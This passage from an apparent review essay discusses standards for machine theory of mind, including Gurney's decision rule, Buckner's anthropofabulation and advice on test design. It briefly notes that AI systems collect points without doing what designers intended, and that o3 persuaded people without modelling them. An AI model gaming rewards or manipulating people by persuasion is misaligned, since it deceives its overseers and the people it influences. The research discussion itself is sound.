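Researchers also disagree about what a machine would have to do to count as having theory of mind.

Computation-matching requires a machine to use the same computation as humans. Hu and colleagues prefer this standard to behaviour-matching. They praise AGENT, a benchmark that trains a model on one situation and tests it on another that follows the same principle. For example, the model might first see a character save effort by crossing a bridge over a pit, then have to predict that a character will go through a hole in a barrier instead of walking round it. A model could make this prediction if it understood that people save effort, but not if it had only memorised answers.

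Millière and Rathkopf think this standard is too strict if it requires the human method. A machine that adds numbers by a general procedure no person uses can still add. They care about whether the method is general and flexible, and they call the insistence on a human method mechanistic chauvinism. The bridge example supports them more than it supports Hu and colleagues, because any sufficiently general method would pass, human or not.

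Another difficulty, given the evidence about heuristics, is that there is no single human computation for a machine to match. A machine that revealed the link with the most points would be using the same method as some people, but that would not qualify it as having theory of mind. Hu and colleagues acknowledge a similar case in arithmetic, where people may sometimes recall a product instead of working it out. Their standard has to mean the computation people use when they *do* reason about minds, and psychologists haven't agreed on what that is.

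To count as having theory of mind, a machine should have to choose flexibly between methods that take little effort and methods that take more. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* defines real theory of mind this way, and the definition fits the human evidence best because it doesn't require people to do something they seldom do.

Gurney's *Causal Model* turns the idea into a procedure that a machine could follow. The machine should reason about another agent's mind when:

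λ₁ × IA + λ₂ × (1 − AT) + λ₃ × |RS − 1| > θ

IA is information asymmetry, or how much the two sides' knowledge differs, from 0 to 1. AT is how far the machine can find the best move by analysis alone, also from 0 to 1. RS is the machine's sophistication divided by its estimate of the other agent's, so |RS − 1| is large when it estimates that their sophistication differs greatly. The λs are weights and θ is a threshold. Below the threshold, the machine falls back on analysis or heuristics. Above it, the machine reasons about the other agent's mind and then decides whether to trust the result. It should trust the result less readily when the situation is complex or the other agent's behaviour reveals little.

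Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold and every weight are 1. A buyer and a seller know rather different things (IA = 0.8), analysis gets the machine halfway (AT = 0.5), and the two are well matched (RS = 1). The sum is 0.8 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.3, which is above the threshold, so the machine should reason about the other's mind. Now suppose both sides know the same things (IA = 0), but the problem is hard (AT = 0.2) and the machine rates itself as the better reasoner (RS = 1.5). The sum is again 1.3 (0 + 0.8 + 0.5).

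The second result is a problem because Gurney says that theory of mind has nothing to work on without a difference in information. He recognises this, and multiplying by IA instead of adding it would solve the problem. He keeps the sum for now because it is more adaptable, and leaves the choice to future experiments. The rule also has no term for effort or for the value of a correct prediction. Stakes count only as one part of complexity, which makes the best move harder to find. The procedure is still a theory with no values for its weights, and Gurney has not yet run the simulations that would test it.

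A flexible machine also needs a way to tell when its reasoning has gone well, which is hard to specify. In one version of Gurney and Marsella's model of the reasoning itself, confidence rises with every explanation that fits. If two rival explanations each fit with a score of 0.8, confidence reaches 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96, even though the observer has no reason to prefer either. Gurney and Marsella state that this confidence means only that the behaviour makes sense, not that the chosen explanation is right. A machine that treated it as sufficient reason to act would be overconfident.

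One standard is to judge a machine by outcomes alone. A hospital that buys a robot wants it to notice when a patient is confused about her medicine, and may not care how it does so. Behaviour-matching, by contrast, would require the robot to reproduce people's mistakes as well as their successes. Judging by outcomes is the easiest standard to apply and often the right one for a buyer. Hu and colleagues accept that when a system could do emotional or physical harm, its developers may want it to succeed however complicated the situation is, even if the test then no longer isolates theory of mind.

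Outcomes in tested situations are a guide to untested ones only if the machine's method carries over. Judging a machine by outcomes also depends on measuring the right outcome. The language model o3 persuaded people without finding out much about them, and according to the paper that reports this, high scores on persuasion tests may reflect how easily people are swayed. Gurney suggests scoring how accurately a machine pictures the other person's mind instead of what happens next, because people often act against their beliefs. That would help, but a person's beliefs are harder to check than their choices.

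It seems fairest to require a general method before claiming that a machine can reason about minds, whether or not people use the same one. Flexible choice between shortcuts and mental-state reasoning is a better standard for claiming that a machine is socially skilled in the way people are. Researchers can apply that standard only by testing the machine both where shortcuts work and where they fail.

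### Do researchers hold machines to an idealised picture of people?

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, argues that critics often judge machines against an exaggerated idea of what people can do. He calls this anthropofabulation, a term he introduced for research on animals in *Morgan's Canon, meet Hume's Dictum* (2013). In some of the comparisons he has in mind, children sat on a familiar caregiver's lap while chimpanzees faced a stranger behind Plexiglas. Researchers overlooked the difference because they assumed that human performance couldn't depend on such support.

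Critics complain that AI systems collect points without doing what the designers intended. Buckner gives an example of people doing the same. Some players of the video game *Fallout 4* spent twelve hours repeatedly building and dismantling a copper statue of a baseball player because each round earned them a little experience. Nobody concluded that they had misunderstood the game. Buckner's remedy is to change the reward, and the same remedy applies to a social test that rewards a shortcut.

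He also describes experiments on *choice blindness*, in which people choose one thing and the experimenter secretly gives them another. Most readily explain why they chose the thing they were given. A teacher who says she thought about what her student knew may likewise be giving a plausible explanation for a choice she made based on the numbers. So people's accounts of their own reasoning are no more reliable a standard than a language model's written reasoning.

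Buckner wrote mainly about systems that recognise images or play games, and deliberately left language aside. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) extends his worry to tests of grammar, where critics may expect near-perfect scores from a model while excusing people's mistakes as slips. It suggests that researchers can be consistent either by excusing some of the model's errors as slips too or by counting people's errors against them under matched conditions.

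The same thing happens with theory of mind. *Agentic Large Language Models* claims that people typically don't show a gap between predicting what another agent will do and acting on that prediction. But in the director task, the adults who reached for the hidden tape very probably knew that the director had never seen it. The gap may well be smaller in people than in the models of 2023 and 2024, but that needs to be measured, and the director task is a good reason not to assume the gap in people is zero.

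A serious reply to Buckner is that people can reason about minds when they have to, and a test of capacity should look for that ability. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* compares its game to the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue. Hardly anyone needs to do this in daily life, but psychologists use the task because its difficulty exposes how reading and attention work. Similarly, a game that few would play can show that people understand how beliefs cause behaviour, even if they seldom use that understanding to persuade anyone.

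The reply is right about capacity, but it requires researchers to give people and machines the same help. In the invented teaching game, people average 68% when left alone. Suppose that after some help everyone reasons and the average rises to 95%. A machine that scores 80% without help does better than people usually do but worse than they can do. A researcher who compares the machine's unaided score with people's best will report only that the machine does worse. If the machine also reaches 95% with help, it and people show equal capacity in the game.

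### Machines have different costs and different blind spots

People use heuristics partly because reasoning about minds takes attention and working memory. A language model has no comparable need for them. Its main constraint is computation, and its developers or users decide how much it can use. In MindGames, o3 won far more often than people when the target's knowledge and values were shown on the screen.

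A limit on computation can still force a model into a shortcut. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can vary how many times it repeats its internal calculations before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who tried to make lamps by putting glow sticks in jars but needed larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few rounds it favoured "jars", the nearest noun. After more rounds it switched to "glow sticks". Someone who tested it with only a few rounds would have concluded that it couldn't solve the problem. Limiting the rounds is a little like testing adults while they repeat a stream of words, except that the experimenter can lift the model's limit completely.

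More computation doesn't always help, though. In Gong and colleagues' comparison, models that reasoned for longer about mental states were sometimes less accurate. For such a model, the drawback of reasoning is extra mistakes rather than tiredness, and a bigger computing budget won't remove it. The human trade-off therefore applies to machines only in broad terms. A machine may still do better with a shortcut, but experiments on people can't establish when it should switch.

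Human and machine shortcuts also lead to different errors. People's simplest shortcut is to assume that others know what they themselves know, so they tend to overestimate what others know. GPT-3.5 underestimated what someone knew in the transparent bag test, and LLaMA2-70B was prone to the same mistake in the stories about faux pas. A test designed to catch people who overlook gaps in others' knowledge would give full marks to a machine that assumes such gaps in every case.

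Differences between human and machine blind spots matter when the two work together. Two colleagues who share a blind spot will miss the same thing, and a machine with a different one might catch it. But people know from experience roughly when to check on one another, for example after someone has missed a meeting. They have no such experience with a machine that makes mistakes when a container is transparent.

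### Designing a better test

Researchers should first build a program that uses only the heuristic. If it does as well as the machine, the machine's success is not evidence of mental-state reasoning. Random choice is too weak a comparison. In MindGames, random disclosures win at most 7.5% of the time, but a program that discussed only its own proposal and the target's favourite could do much better. Researchers should publish the heuristic program's score beside the machine's, along with scores for the crude rules that suit machines, such as "the character is always mistaken".

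Next, the test should vary the stakes separately from whether an item can be solved without considering anyone's beliefs. If high stakes always coincide with a need to consider beliefs, a machine that works harder whenever more points are on offer will seem to recognise when beliefs matter. Offering points may not affect how a machine answers, so researchers could instead deduct some for every hundred words of reasoning. A flexible machine would then write little when it can solve an item without considering beliefs, and more when it can't and the item is worth enough points.

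Researchers should also test what a machine does when nobody mentions beliefs. Hu and colleagues point out that people readily see goals and even emotions in simple shapes moving on a screen, whereas language models often need a prompt before they consider mental states. A question such as "What does Sally think?" directs the model to Sally's beliefs, which a person watching her would have to think of unprompted. Machines have an advantage as subjects because an experimenter can let one copy act and question another copy, so the question can't influence the action, whereas with people she needs two groups.

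People should get the same items as the model, with the same instructions, examples and practice. Otherwise nobody knows whether an altered item is easy, and a difference in preparation can be mistaken for a difference in ability. A person who answers twenty items in a row may also learn what the experimenter is looking for, while a model usually starts each one afresh. Gurney and Marsella predict that failed attempts to understand someone affect the next attempt, which would happen to the person but not to the model. Giving each person a single item, as Strachan and colleagues did with their altered stories, avoids both problems.

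Finally, researchers should say in advance which claim they are testing, because the evidence required depends on the claim. Buckner warns that words such as "real" and "genuine" let critics raise the standard each time a machine meets it. The phrase "real theory of mind" can cause the same problem unless someone has written down what would count.

| Claim about a machine | Evidence that would support it |
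|---|---|
| It handles a certain social situation well | Good results in that situation, including its rare and awkward cases |
| It can reason about beliefs | Success where known shortcuts fail, with help and ample computation allowed |
| It reasons about beliefs unprompted | The same success when nobody has mentioned beliefs |
| It chooses well between shortcuts and reasoning | More reasoning when the shortcut fails and the stakes justify it, and less otherwise |
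| It reasons about beliefs as people do | The same errors as people who reason, and similar steps inside the machine |

By this table, o3's failure to persuade the rational bot is good evidence of what o3 does unprompted but weaker evidence of what it can do, because o1-preview, an earlier model from the same company, won three times as many games after it saw an example of a successful one.
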